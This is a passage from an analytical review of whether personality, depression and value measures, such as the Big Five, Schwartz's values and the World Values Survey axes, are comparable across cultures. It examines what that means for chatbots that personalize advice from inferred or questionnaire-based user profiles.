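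That is encouraging for psychological profiles in general, but it doesn't establish the second assumption, because the model could write a different explanation for each person. "Conscientious" might explain a wish for job security in one profile and dissatisfaction with a dull job in another. American opinion surveys also can't show what happens across countries. Laajaj and colleagues found that conscientiousness did not predict income in most of the poorer countries they studied, which is a reason for caution, although the questionnaire may be the cause.

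### From a text to a trait

In *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users*, Peters and Matz (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 estimate people's Big Five traits from their Facebook posts. The estimates correlated with the users' own questionnaire scores at 0.29 on average. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites a range of 0.25 to 0.40 from another study. A correlation of 0.29 accounts for about 8% of the variation in questionnaire scores. If the scores are normally distributed, a system that used these estimates to label each user as above or below average would be right about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Newer models may do better, but they can't infer a trait that someone's posts don't express.

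A model may also make more errors at one end of a trait than at the other. When Zhao and colleagues asked Gemma to identify the trait behind a stated preference, it was right every time for the high ends of the traits and only about 9% of the time for the low ends. They suspect that training on human ratings has made models avoid unflattering descriptions, such as "low in openness" for a user who likes routine. If a taste for routine is more common in one country than in another, the model will make more mistakes about people in the first country, even if it treats every text the same way.

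The same bias affected how Gemma used trait labels. When the prompt contained labels but no preference text, Gemma correctly answered 97.5% of the questions for highly extraverted users and none for introverted users. Guessing would have given 25%. AlignX also puts labels such as "Low Agreeableness" into prompts, but it trains its model to use them, which may reduce the problem.

What people write also depends on the occasion. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) tried to separate stable traits from momentary states. They took three posts by each of 1,667 Reddit users, with each user's posts coming from three different forums, and scored all 5,001 posts on 26 dimensions: the Big Five, ten Schwartz values, five scales of motivation and basic needs, and six attitudes to risk. To score each post, one tool extracted features by matching words against dictionaries,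 and another used GPT-4o to find psychological patterns. GPT-4o then used each set of features to answer 171 questionnaire items as if it were the post's author.

For each dimension, they calculated the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance that comes from stable differences between people:

ICC = *V*(between people) / [*V*(between people) + *V*(within people)]

The average ICC was 0.26 with the dictionary tool and 0.28 with the GPT-4o tool, so 72% to 74% of the variance was between posts by the same person. Harry and colleagues conclude that context shapes what people express two to three times as much as their stable traits do.

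However, the variance within people also includes measurement error, and there seems to be a lot of it. The two tools' scores for the same dimension correlated at only 0.06 on average. Harry and colleagues reply that the two tools' profiles of the same post correlated at 0.71 across all 26 dimensions. But this calculation appears to use the scores before standardization, when some dimensions run from 1 to 5 and others from −1 to 7. If so, the profiles of two unrelated people would also correlate.

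Even the 26% for stable traits is doubtful. Harry and colleagues acknowledge that averages of three posts contain sampling error, which inflates the differences between people. If their calculation doesn't correct for this, random scores would produce an ICC of (1/3) / (1/3 + 1) = 0.25, because an average of three random scores has a third of the variance of a single one. With the dictionary tool, the ICCs for all 26 dimensions were between 0.25 and 0.27. Correcting the two averages on this basis would attribute about 2% and 5% of the variance to stable traits. It is hard to say more without self-reports from the users.

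The scores do contain some information, since they differ between forums in predictable ways. Posts in a suicide forum scored higher on neuroticism, and those in a personal finance forum scored higher on security and achievement. These differences can help with personalization, but they can also distort it. If people in one country mostly ask a chatbot about their debts and people in another mostly ask about novels, the first group will look more concerned with security, regardless of their personalities.

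Harry and colleagues also had three reward models score identical replies with and without a description of the user. Developers use these models in training to predict how much people will like a reply. The scores gave no consistent indication of what a distressed user wants. Describing the user as distressed raised one model's scores by 0.76 standard deviations and lowered the other two models' scores by more than one. Those two models' scores fell almost as much when the user was described as confident and driven, so the drop may reflect the presence of a description more than its content.

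### Depression in Black and White users' posts

*Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on the first assumption. Depression is not one of the Big Five, but it is related to neuroticism. Rai and colleagues recruited 868 American Facebook users, half Black and half White. The two groups were similar in age and had the same balance of women and men. Participants shared their status updates and completed the PHQ-9, a common depression questionnaire.

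Earlier research had found that depressed people use "I", "me" and "my" more often, and this was true of the White participants. The Black participants used these words more overall, but their use did not vary with depression. In measurement terms, the words had a clear loading on depression for White participants and almost none for Black participants, and the intercepts also differed. A system that counted these words would flag Black users more often without distinguishing those who were depressed.

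Rai and colleagues also identified 23 topics of negative emotion that were associated with depression in the whole sample. Five of them, including self-criticism and despair, were associated with it only among White participants. For the other 18, the difference between the groups was not significant, so the two groups may share many markers of depression.

They then trained models to predict depression scores from one group's posts and tested them on both groups. The table gives the correlations between predicted and actual scores for their better set of models.

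| Posts used for training | Tested on White users | Tested on Black users |
|---|---|---|
| White users' | 0.392 | 0.132 |
| Black users' | 0.204 | 0.126 |

With about 434 people in each group, the gap between 0.392 and 0.132 is very unlikely to be due to chance. By the same calculation as before, a system that labelled users as above or below average in depression would be right for about 63% of the White users and 54% of the Black users. The model trained on Black users' own posts predicted their depression no better than the one trained on White users' posts.

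Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in Black Americans' language, or may show in markers they did not examine, such as tone of voice. De Freitas (2024) objects in a published reply, *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, that Facebook posts are public and that people who face prejudice may keep such feelings for private settings. People may be more open with a chatbot, and newer language models may be better at interpreting what they write. This is a fair objection to the broader claim about language, and it also means that a developer can't assume a scoring rule built on public posts will work for private chats.

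In *Large language models for depression prediction*, Wang (2024) criticizes Rai and colleagues for using an older language model, BERT, in one set of models without adapting it to the task, and for omitting details such as training and test set sizes. Wang also finds it odd that models trained on Black users' posts worked better for White users, since models usually do best on the kind of text they were trained on. The markers of depression may be the same in both groups but weaker in Black users' posts, in which case a model could learn them from either group and would do better on White users' posts. The PHQ-9 might also measure depression less accurately among Black participants, which would lower every correlation in the right-hand column.

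Peters and Matz found that GPT's estimates of several traits were more accurate for women and for younger people. They mention biased training data and differences in how people express themselves online as possible reasons. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) found in *Investigating Large Language Models in Inferring Personality Traits from User Conversations* that GPT-4o's performance differed between people with and without symptoms of depression.

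### Other languages

Siddique, Bertero and Fung (2018), in *GlobalTrait*, found that words with similar meanings in English, Spanish, Dutch and Italian do not necessarily signal the same personality traits. They therefore mapped words from the other three languages into English separately for each trait, so that an Italian word that signals extraversion is placed near English words that signal it. With this mapping, the average F-score, a measure of classification accuracy, rose from 65 to 73.4 across Spanish, Dutch and Italian. The method requires texts from people whose traits are known, and the study covered only European languages.

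*Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to score matched English and Japanese dialogues on the Big Five. The gap between English and Japanese scores varied with the situation, so adding a fixed number of points to every Japanese score would not remove it. The gap was among the largest in emotional chats between speakers with no assigned personality, and in dialogues where a neurotic salesperson argued rationally. But language models wrote the dialogues, so the gap could come from the writing as easily as from the scoring.

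Neither study tests whether a current model is equally accurate about real speakers of different languages. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) notes that evaluations have relied largely on synthetic data or on labels from crowd workers. To compare accuracy across languages, a developer would need users in several countries to share their conversations and fill in a questionnaire. The developer could then regress the model's scores on the questionnaire scores in each group and compare the slopes, intercepts and scatter, which is essentially what Rai and colleagues did with single words. This works only if the questionnaire is comparable between the groups, and face-to-face surveys in poorer countries suggest that achieving comparability will often be the hardest part.

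### Language models that fill in questionnaires

In two 2026 studies, language models answered questionnaires on behalf of people. The studies are only indirect evidence about scoring real users, because the models did not read anything users had written. *Position* (2025), a paper on testing AI systems, argues that treating a model's questionnaire score as equivalent to a human's requires a test of invariance. Still, the studies give some idea of the assumptions about people reflected in the models' answers, and of how those assumptions vary with the scale and the language.

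Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, used 272 Taiwanese students' answers to seven Chinese-language questionnaires on personality, empathy, loneliness and other subjects. They gave 14 Llama and Qwen models a student's answers to one questionnaire and asked the models to predict that student's answers to the other six. The larger models reproduced the pattern of correlations between scales but exaggerated it. In the most extreme case, a difference of 0.10 between two correlations in the student data became about 0.15 in the model's predictions.

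Part of the exaggeration may come from noise in the students' answers, which weakens the human correlations. When Hsu and colleagues corrected for this noise at the level of the seven questionnaires, the larger models still exaggerated the correlations. The exaggeration disappeared when they corrected all 16 subscales separately, but that correction is unreliable because several subscales have only two items.

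The exaggeration was greater among three scales that Hsu and colleagues class as culturally specific (peace of mind, and seeing oneself as independent of or connected to others) than among eight they consider stable across cultures. But three scales form only three pairs, and one pair, peace of mind and independence, accounts for much of the difference. If a personalization system filled in missing traits this way, it could give users more stereotyped profiles than their answers justify. Data from Taiwanese students alone can't show whether users in Taiwan would be affected more than users elsewhere.

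The main variable in *Calibrated to Whom?* (Asseri and Asseri, 2026) is language. Asseri and Asseri tested JEV, a model that outputs a probability for each answer option instead of text. JEV answered a 24-item survey of national values as 12 imaginary Saudis and 12 imaginary Americans, in English and Arabic. They compared the gap between its Saudi and American answers with the gap in the psychologist Geert Hofstede's published scores for the two countries. Measured along the direction of Hofstede's gap, JEV's gap was 87% as large in English and 62% as large in Arabic. In both languages, JEV also departed from Hofstede's scores in other ways, especially by reversing the difference in long-term orientation.

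Asseri and Asseri mixed the languages to find out what caused the drop. Arabic survey items reduced the gap by 29.5 percentage points, while an Arabic description of the imaginary person reduced it by only 3.9. One item states that employees should never break an organization's rules. In English, the imaginary Saudis agreed more strongly than the Americans, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale, but in Arabic the difference was only 0.06. *AIPsychoBench* (2025) reports that language models' own personality scores also vary with the questionnaire's language, with extraversion 8.2% higher in Russian than in English.

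This resembles differential item functioning, except that the respondents aren't real people. Asseri and Asseri used only one Arabic translation, so they can't tell whether the language or the translator's choices caused the difference. They also can't tell which version is closer to how Saudis would answer today, because no Saudis took part and Hofstede's scores come from older, unmatched samples.

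## Schwartz's values as user profiles

Values describe what people think is worth pursuing, whereas personality traits describe how they tend to behave. Values may be more useful to a chatbot that gives advice. If a user asks whether to take a better-paid job far from their parents, it helps to know how much they care about success and family. Schwartz's theory of values also has a dimension for concern about losing face, which the Big Five lacks.

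### The circle and the questionnaire

Schwartz defines values as goals that people pursue across many situations and that differ in importance from person to person. His 1992 theory had ten values. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) increased the number to 19, mostly by splitting the original ten. Power, for example, became power over people and power through wealth, and the theory gained separate values for face and humility.

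The values form a circle. Neighbouring values are compatible, so one action can often serve both hedonism (pleasure) and stimulation (excitement). Opposite values are in tension. For example, quitting a safe job might bring stimulation but reduce security. Researchers usually divide the circle into four groups. Openness to change, which includes self-direction and stimulation, lies opposite conservation, which includes security, tradition and conformity. Self-enhancement, which covers power and achievement, lies opposite self-transcendence, which covers care for other people and nature. Face lies between self-enhancement and conservation. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) compare the circle to a colour wheel, which can be divided into as many named colours as is convenient.

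In Schwartz's first questionnaire, people rated 57 abstract values, which worked less well with adolescents and people with little schooling. Each item in the Portrait Values Questionnaire instead describes a person by what they find important, such as never being shamed by anyone, and respondents answer "How much is this person like you?" on a scale from 1 to 6. The current version has 57 items, three for each of 19 values, and the European Social Survey uses a 21-item version.

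Some people rate nearly everything as important, so researchers often centre the scores. They average a person's three answers for each value and subtract that person's average across all items. A centred score of 0.8 for caring means that the person rates caring 0.8 points above their own average, and a negative score means that they rate the value below that average.

### From a profile to advice

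Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, used such scores to adapt a chatbot's advice. A nationally representative sample of 959 Americans filled in the 57-item questionnaire. From their responses, Poole and Jahanbakhsh picked 152 profiles that differed as much as possible, with each value ranked first in eight of them. They also had language models write 1,501 scenarios in which values from different parts of the circle conflict. In one, a woman is exhausted from caring for her sick mother but insists that she can manage. Her niece or nephew has drafted a rota of helpers and worries that proposing it will embarrass her.

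A language model first rates the relevance of each value to the scenario as 0, 0.5 or 1. The system then calculates

*s* = *u* × *r*

where *u* is the user's centred score for a value and *r* is its relevance. The two values with the highest *s* become the targets. The prompt tells the chatbot to give advice consistent with them, and names up to two relevant values with negative scores as lower priorities.

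Suppose that caring for close relatives and avoiding upsetting people are fully relevant to the rota scenario, and that face is half relevant. A user has centred scores of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.6 for these three values. Multiplying each score by its relevance gives 0.8, 0.2 and 0.3, so the targets are caring and face. If the user's face score were −0.2, the targets would be caring and avoiding upset, and the prompt would tell the chatbot to give face a lower priority.

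When few of the relevant values have positive scores, the rule can rank a value above one that is both more relevant and more important to the user. For example, a fully relevant value with a score of −0.4 gets −0.4, while a half-relevant value with a score of −0.6 gets −0.3 and ranks higher.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh also tried two methods that act inside the model. Activation steering adds a fixed pattern for each target value to the model's internal activity as it writes. The other method trains a small set of extra weights for each value by direct preference optimization, the technique used for AlignX. They combined each method with the targeted prompt.

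To measure success, Poole and Jahanbakhsh had GPT-4o-mini rate how strongly each reply expressed each value, without showing it the user's profile. They then calculated the rank correlation between these ratings and the user's scores for the relevant values. The correlation is 1 if the ratings and scores put the values in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The table gives the average correlations for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, along with a language model's ratings of how well the replies were reasoned.

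| What the system used | Rank correlation with the user's values | Logical quality (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | .131 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | .133 | 3.95 |
| All 19 values in the prompt | .292 | 3.64 |
| Targeted prompt | .372 | 3.81 |
| Targeted prompt and activation steering | .478 | 3.16 |
| Targeted prompt and extra weights | .522 | 3.41 |

Demographic information made almost no difference, which is a good reason to ask people about their values instead of guessing from their group. The targeted prompt also did better than the full profile. Poole and Jahanbakhsh attribute this to selecting the relevant values and contrasting them with less important ones, and the contrast seems to account for most of the improvement. When they removed the lower priorities from the prompt in a smaller test, the correlation fell from .363 to .295, about the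 same as with all 19 values. The system therefore depends heavily on which scores are negative.

### Uneven gains and human checks

The gains varied across users. With the best method, the average correlation ranged from .41 to .61, depending on which value a user ranked first. Self-enhancement values were the hardest for the model to express and self-transcendence values the easiest. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that training has made the model cautious and prosocial, and so less likely to advise users to pursue status or money. If so, personalization would be less accurate for a population in which more people put achievement first, even if the questionnaire measured their values perfectly.

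The correlation of .522 shows that the model can follow a profile, but not that the profile is accurate, because the same scores are used as the input and to evaluate the output. If a mistranslated item made a user seem more concerned about face than they are, the model would give advice that protects face, and that advice would count as a success in the evaluation.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh also ran two studies to check the language models' ratings against people's. In the first, 52 people rated the logic of 299 replies. They gave replies from the best method an average of 3.88, while the language model gave them 3.41, so the table may overstate the loss of quality. But agreement was low: on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it was .21 between a person and the language model, and only .10 between two people.

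In the second study, 51 people each rated how strongly ten replies expressed certain values. The targeted prompt raised their ratings of the target values from 4.44 to 4.62 on a six-point scale and left ratings of the other values unchanged. This is the intended effect, but it is small. Individual ratings correlated with GPT-4o-mini's at .48, which is respectable for such a subjective judgment. The study didn't include the two highest-scoring methods or measure whether people wanted such advice. Poole and Jahanbakhsh left preference out deliberately because people's opinions of a reply also depend on its other qualities.

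They also acknowledge that the system assumes a scenario involves the same values for everyone. This limitation matters across cultures because one family may see a rota as ordinary help, while another may see it as a public sign that the aunt has failed. Even with perfect profiles, the system would treat face as equally relevant to both families.

### "Validated across cultures"

All the profiles came from Americans, so the case for using the system elsewhere rests on earlier research. Poole and Jahanbakhsh describe Schwartz's framework as "validated across cultures", which is fair for the circular arrangement of values but much less so for the scores.

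The 21-item version has the longest record. Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz (2008), in *Bringing Values Back In*, point out that earlier studies had found the circle in 67 nations without strict tests of invariance. They ran such tests on answers from 39,596 people in 20 countries, nearly all in Europe. The questionnaire was meant to measure ten values but could separate only seven, so they merged some neighbouring values. The seven reached metric invariance, but scalar invariance held only within subsets of the countries. Sheppard and colleagues say this version has partial scalar invariance across cultures, but partial invariance doesn't correct a score that simply averages the answers.

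Results for the longer questionnaire depend on the test. As described earlier, an exact test across eight countries supported scalar invariance for 10 of the 19 values, and an approximate test supported it for all 19. The countries were Israel, New Zealand and six in Europe, all fairly rich. Cieciuch and colleagues had dropped nine of the 57 items for measuring their values poorly, and three values passed the approximate test only after the researchers doubled the permitted variance of the differences between countries.

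In the exact test, seven values lacked scalar invariance in all eight countries: achievement, face, tradition, humility, dependability and the two kinds of conformity. Most of these concern a person's standing with others and obligations to them, where one might expect cultures to differ. They include face, the axis that makes Schwartz's list attractive.

Schwartz and Cieciuch's much broader study covers 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, who answered the current 57-item questionnaire in 32 languages. The table shows how far the comparative fit index (CFI) fell at each step. The usual limit is a drop of .010.

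| Group of values | Fall when loadings must be equal | Further fall when intercepts must be equal |
|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | .006 | .070 |
| Openness to change | .011 | .107 |
| Conservation | .007 | .068 |
| Self-enhancement | .018 | .120 |

Schwartz and Cieciuch conclude that three of the four groups of values have metric invariance, although openness to change is slightly over the limit for loss of model fit. Self-enhancement failed even the configural test until they allowed for similar wording in some of its items. Scalar invariance failed for all four groups, with fit falling by about seven to twelve times the limit. They had expected this with so many cultural groups and suggest that smaller sets of countries might pass, but they say average scores can't be compared across all 49.

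Metric invariance is still valuable, because the relationships between values and other variables differ between countries. Davidov and colleagues describe research in which tradition and self-direction separated the supporters of different Israeli parties in 1988. In Italy in 2001, the main contrast was between security and power on one side and universalism and benevolence on the other. A high tradition score may therefore predict a user's politics well in one country and poorly in another.

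### Where the circle is less clear

Schwartz and Cieciuch tested the circle with multidimensional scaling, which places more highly correlated values closer together on a flat map. When they pooled the 49 groups with equal weight, all 19 values appeared in the predicted order. They then compared each group's map with the pooled one. On the first dimension, which separates personal from social concerns, congruence was above .90 in every group. On the second, which separates growth from self-protection, it was above .90 in 40 groups and below .85 in Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines.

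The circle tends to be less clear in less developed societies. Congruence on the second dimension correlated at .48 with the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. The fit of the self-enhancement model correlated with the index at .55. Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that where resources are scarce, people have less reason to distinguish between kinds of self-interest, such as wealth, influence and success.

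An older study of 38 countries, *Structural equivalence of the values domain across cultures* (2008), used the earlier questionnaire of abstract values and also found a stronger contrast between growth and protection in more developed countries. Sampling error could explain some of the deviations from the average circle, but not all of them. Students fitted the circle better than teachers, who are also well educated, so a lack of schooling can't fully explain poor fit.

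These studies probably understate the problem for chatbots with a wide audience. Schwartz and Cieciuch used samples that other researchers had recruited for their own purposes. The Ghanaian sample had 400 people with an average age of 23, who answered in English. If the circle is blurred in this group, it may well be more blurred among older Ghanaians who never learned English, but the study didn't include them.

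In *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave the 57-item questionnaire to 9,590 people in China aged 11 to 60. They say the results reaffirm the theory's cross-cultural consistency, but they tested invariance only between groups within China. Scalar invariance held easily between men and women. Between age groups, metric invariance held except for a slightly excessive fall in fit for self-enhancement, but scalar invariance failed for all four groups of values, with falls in CFI of .024 to .032. Scores may therefore not be comparable even between people who live in the same country and answer in the same language. Wang and colleagues suspect that rapid social change has given different generations different baselines.

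Most values appeared roughly where the theory places them, but dependability did not. The theory places it next to caring, but in the Chinese data it lay on the other side of the circle, between self-enhancement and conservation. Wang and colleagues suggest that Chinese people see being trustworthy as a duty and a condition of success. The two security values were also closer to universalism than the theory predicts, perhaps because people think of their own safety as part of everyone's.

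Such shifts could affect the advice a user gets. Poole and Jahanbakhsh expect each target value to pull a reply towards its neighbours on the circle and away from its opposites, and they count this as an advantage of the theory. For a Chinese user who prizes dependability, that pull could be in the wrong direction. A model trained on the standard circle might recommend warmth and personal sacrifice when the user meant keeping commitments at work.

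### Why the order can match when the scores don't

Schwartz's circle of values is based only on correlations, which don't change when every answer to an item rises by the same amount. Suppose the Hindi translation of a tradition item is easier to agree with, and everyone in India answers it half a point higher. India's average for tradition goes up, but the circle stays the same, because people who value tradition more than their neighbours still score higher on it and tend to value conformity too.

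The circle could therefore replicate perfectly in every country even if every intercept differed. Its replication is evidence that people organize their values in similar ways, but it doesn't show that a score of 4.5 for tradition means the same thing in two countries.

This is a problem for Schwartz and Cieciuch's conclusion that metric invariance is enough to compare value hierarchies, meaning the order of importance of the values, across cultures. Researchers obtain a hierarchy by ranking average scores, and those averages depend on the intercepts. In the Chinese study, security of society ranked first in the whole sample, but it is seventh when the 19 values are ordered by their medians across the 49 groups. The circle can't show whether Chinese people care more about a stable society, as Wang and colleagues believe, or the Chinese items are easier to endorse.

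### What centring corrects

Centring might seem to solve the problem, since it compares each person only with themselves. It does solve part of it. The centred score for a value is

*c* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃) / 3 − (sum of all 57 answers) / 57

If people in one group add 0.4 points to every answer, both terms rise by 0.4 and *c* doesn't change. Centring therefore removes any constant shift, including one caused by acquiescence.

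If only one item has a higher intercept, by 0.5 points, the first term rises by 0.5 / 3, or about 0.167, and the second by 0.5 / 57, or about 0.009. The score for that value still rises by about 0.16, and the other 18 values each fall by about 0.01, although their items have not changed. If all three items for a value are 0.5 points too high, its score rises by 0.47 and the others fall by 0.03. Centring therefore removes little of the error in the biased value and adds a small error to all the others.

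An error of 0.16 on a six-point scale can change how values rank, because many values have similar scores. Schwartz and Cieciuch give the median of the 49 groups' average scores for each of the 19 values. When these medians are arranged in order, 16 of the 18 gaps between neighboring values are small enough for this one biased item to reverse their order. Individuals' scores vary more than these averages do, so fewer of their rankings would change. But each value's raw score is an average of three whole numbers, so ties and near-ties are common.

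In Poole and Jahanbakhsh's system, a small error matters most when a score is near zero. The biased item would give a user whose true score for face is −0.1 a score of 0.06. The chatbot could then protect face when it should give it less weight. Subtracting the same number from all of a person's scores never changes their order, so centring can't correct a wrong ranking. It only determines which scores are negative and how much a relevance rating of 0.5 changes each score.

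The failed scalar tests don't show how large the remaining errors are. Schwartz and Cieciuch ran those tests on uncentred answers, and a constant shift can itself cause a failure. If three items have loadings of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 and everyone in a group adds 0.4 to each answer, a half-unit difference in the value would explain increases of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, leaving a mismatch of 0.1 on two of the items. This mismatch counts against scalar invariance, even though centring would remove the whole shift. To find out how much bias is left, researchers would need to compare the items' intercepts after removing such shifts.

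Centring also works less well near the ends of the scale. Someone who would honestly answer 6 to the caring items can't go any higher, so a habit of agreeing raises their answers about power but not those about caring. After centring, they seem to care less about other people than they do.

Researchers also disagree about whether the average that centring removes is only a nuisance. Borg and Bardi argue that it can be meaningful, since some people may find more things important in life than others do. In a simulation reported in the preprint *Caveats of Non-Ipsatization of Basic Values*, Rudnev (2021) found that centring made scores more accurate under some conditions. Uncentred scores were biased when the shared tendency behind all the answers was strong, but centring tended to add bias when the values were positively correlated with one another or with that tendency. Rudnev concludes that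 no general rule is possible, so a developer can't assume that centring suits every population equally well.

A centred profile doesn't show how a user differs from other people. Power over people has a median of −1.40 across the 49 groups, so people typically rate it well below their other values. A user with a score of −0.4 is unusually interested in being in charge. But because the score is still negative, the prompt could list power as a low priority in a scenario about whether to apply for a management job. Comparing the user with others from the same country would show what is distinctive about them. The developer would again need comparable intercepts to tell whether the user cares more about power than people in another country do.

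## The World Values Survey axes and the dispute over whether invariance is necessary

Schwartz's values mostly passed the metric test across 49 cultural groups but failed the scalar test. The best-known axes from the World Values Survey, which has polled people in about 100 countries since 1981, do worse on these tests. Researchers use these axes to compare countries and, more recently, to place chatbots' answers on a map of national cultures. The axes' creators have long acknowledged that the answers that make up each axis correlate weakly within many countries. They argue that this doesn't matter because invariance tests are unsuitable for measures of culture.

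### From ten questions to two axes

One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival to self-expression values. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart and the sociologist Wayne Baker derived both in 2000 from ten survey questions. They averaged the answers in each of 65 societies, factor-analysed the averages, and found that two factors accounted for about 70% of the variation between societies. At the traditional end, people attach great importance to God, take pride in their nation, respect authority, reject abortion, and want children to learn obedience and faith. At the survival end, people put economic and physical security before self-expression, tend to be unhappy and distrustful, reject homosexuality, and rarely sign petitions.

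Because the factors come from national averages, they describe how countries differ, and people within a country may not differ in the same way. Suppose that 20% of people accept divorce in one country, 50% in another and 80% in a third, and that the same percentages have signed a petition. The national averages correlate perfectly, yet within each country, people who have signed a petition may be no more likely than others to accept divorce. If so, an axis based on these two questions would separate the countries well, but among users from the same country, the answer to one question would not help a chatbot predict the answer to the other.

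Christian Welzel, who developed the theory behind the axes with Inglehart, later introduced an index of emancipative values, meaning a desire for freedom from domination. It averages the answers to 12 questions in four groups:

- Autonomy: whether children should learn independence and imagination, and not obedience.
- Choice: whether divorce, abortion and homosexuality are acceptable.
- Equality: whether women should have the same claim as men to education, jobs and political leadership.
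- Voice: whether free speech and more say in government, at work and in the community should be priorities.

### How the measures did in the tests

Few researchers had tested any of these measures for invariance before the 2010s. Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, describes a 2016 study by Alemán and Woods, who used surveys from 1981 to 2014 to test both axes and the newer index of emancipative values. They concluded that most of the measures were comparable only among a small number of rich Western societies. But their test of emancipative values used 11 of the index's 12 questions and two of its four parts, and covered only four of the ten cultural zones into which Welzel divides the world, three of them with a single country each.

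Sokolov tested the full index in all ten zones, using surveys from 2010 to 2014 and weighting every national sample to 1,500 people. In some zones the model did not converge until he dropped certain questions. In every zone, at least one question had a loading that was below 0.30, not significantly different from zero, or negative. A negative loading means that people with stronger emancipative values are less likely to give the answer meant to express them. The index therefore failed the configural test, the weakest of the four. Some loadings differed even between the three Western zones that contain the most developed countries.

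Choice was the exception. Its three questions had high loadings in all the zones, and an approximate Bayesian test supported scalar invariance across all the countries. Sokolov cautions that researchers are still unsure how best to use this test.

### An index as a total

Welzel and Inglehart (2016), in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*, reply that the factor model is wrong for their measures. The factor model assumes that a measure is reflective, meaning that an unobserved attribute causes people's answers, so the answers should correlate. In a formative or composite measure, the answers define the attribute, and its creators only have to say what goes into the total. Bratt (2025), in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, gives the example of alcohol consumption. A researcher can add up units of beer, wine and spirits even if people who drink more beer don't also drink more wine.

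On this view, the index of emancipative values is simply

*C* = (autonomy + choice + equality + voice) / 4

The emancipative values index measures how close a society comes to an ideal of freedom and equality. A society can get closer by accepting divorce or by valuing free speech, and these two attitudes don't have to be correlated.

This is a good reason not to demand high correlations between the parts, but each part must still be comparable across countries. If a glass of wine is twice as large in one country, counting glasses will understate how much people drink there. Similarly, if a translation makes "obedience" sound harsher, fewer people will choose it as a quality for children, and that country's autonomy score will be too high, even if the index is defined as a composite.

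In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022) object that the index's defenders don't give a sufficient theoretical reason for treating values as a composite or discuss the disadvantages this creates for validation. One disadvantage is that if the index is correct by definition, no pattern of answers can count against it.

Sokolov also doubts that the index is a composite. If the next survey left out one of the four parts, Sokolov argues, researchers would probably estimate countries' scores from the other three and expect similar results, which suggests that the parts are interchangeable signs of a single attribute. This argument isn't decisive, since beer sales may also predict wine sales without either being a sign of a hidden attribute.

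For personalization, a bigger problem is that users with different values can have the same total. One user might score 1 for choice and equality and 0 for autonomy and voice, while another has the opposite scores. Both have an index of 0.5. A chatbot that knew only the index couldn't tell which of them would welcome advice on raising an obedient child. Units of alcohol from beer and wine can be added together because they have much the same effect on the body, but there is no such reason to treat a point for divorce and a point for free speech as equivalent in a conversation.

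Totals can mislead researchers for the same reason. Across about 60 countries, the index correlated at 0.83 with a measure of effective democracy. But its choice component alone correlated at 0.81 and equality at 0.73, compared with 0.58 for voice and 0.57 for autonomy. Together, choice and equality explained 66.1% of the variation in that measure, almost as much as the full index (68.5%). Voice no longer contributed significantly once Sokolov accounted for either choice or equality.

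### What national averages can predict

The defenders' best evidence is how well the averages predict other national characteristics. According to Welzel and Inglehart, their measures explain 60% to 80% of the variation in several dozen indicators of development, cultural heritage and institutional performance across some 100 countries. They argue that such external links test validity better than correlations between items do. In a reply published in Rudnev's *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism* (2016), Welzel complained that scholars often dismiss a measure for lacking internal coherence even when it is strongly linked to what it should predict.

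They have a good explanation for why a measure can work for countries but not for individuals. Individual answers contain a lot of random error, and averaging removes most of it. If the error in one person's answer has a standard deviation of 1 point, the error in the average of 1,500 people's answers has a standard deviation of 1/√1500, or about 0.026 points.

But averaging doesn't reduce an error that everyone in a country shares. Sokolov imagines two countries where people have the same favourable view of something and answer on a four-point scale. If people in one country prefer extreme answers and those in the other avoid them, the first country's average could approach 4 and the second's could approach 3. Such a shift can also strengthen correlations between national averages, because it affects many questions in the same direction. In a simulation, country-level error could easily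 make the correlation between averages twice as strong as the correlation between individuals' answers.

To measure the effect in real data, Sokolov compared countries' choice scores with the share of people willing to fight for their country. The correlation was −0.499 with simple averages and −0.443 after a correction for measurement error. Most of the correlation survived the correction, which favours the defenders. However, choice is the only part of the index that passed the test, and making the same correction for the other parts would require a factor model that fits them.

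Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023) argue in *Evidence of validity does not rule out systematic bias* that findings can match a theory's predictions and still be biased. The bias may even produce the match. For example, if people in richer countries are less inclined to agree with authoritative-sounding statements, regardless of content, a scale made of such statements will correlate with wealth and everything that goes with it.

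### Answers near the end of a scale

Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023, first published online in 2021) argue in *Non-invariance?* that invariance tests fail largely for arithmetic reasons. When nearly everyone in a country chooses the lowest or highest possible answer to a survey question, answers hardly vary, so they can't correlate much with anything. The loadings then look weak even if people understand the question perfectly.

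The item response curve for a yes-or-no question shows how this happens. Suppose a question has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 in two countries, so it works identically in both. In the first country, the average person is at *ξ* = 0 and has a 50% chance of saying yes, while someone one unit higher has a 73% chance. In the second, the average person is at *ξ* = −3 and has a 5% chance, while someone one unit higher has a 12% chance. The same one-unit difference in the attribute raises the chance of a yes by 23 percentage points in the first country and 7 in the second. An analyst who fits straight lines will find unequal loadings and may wrongly conclude that the question means something different in the second country.

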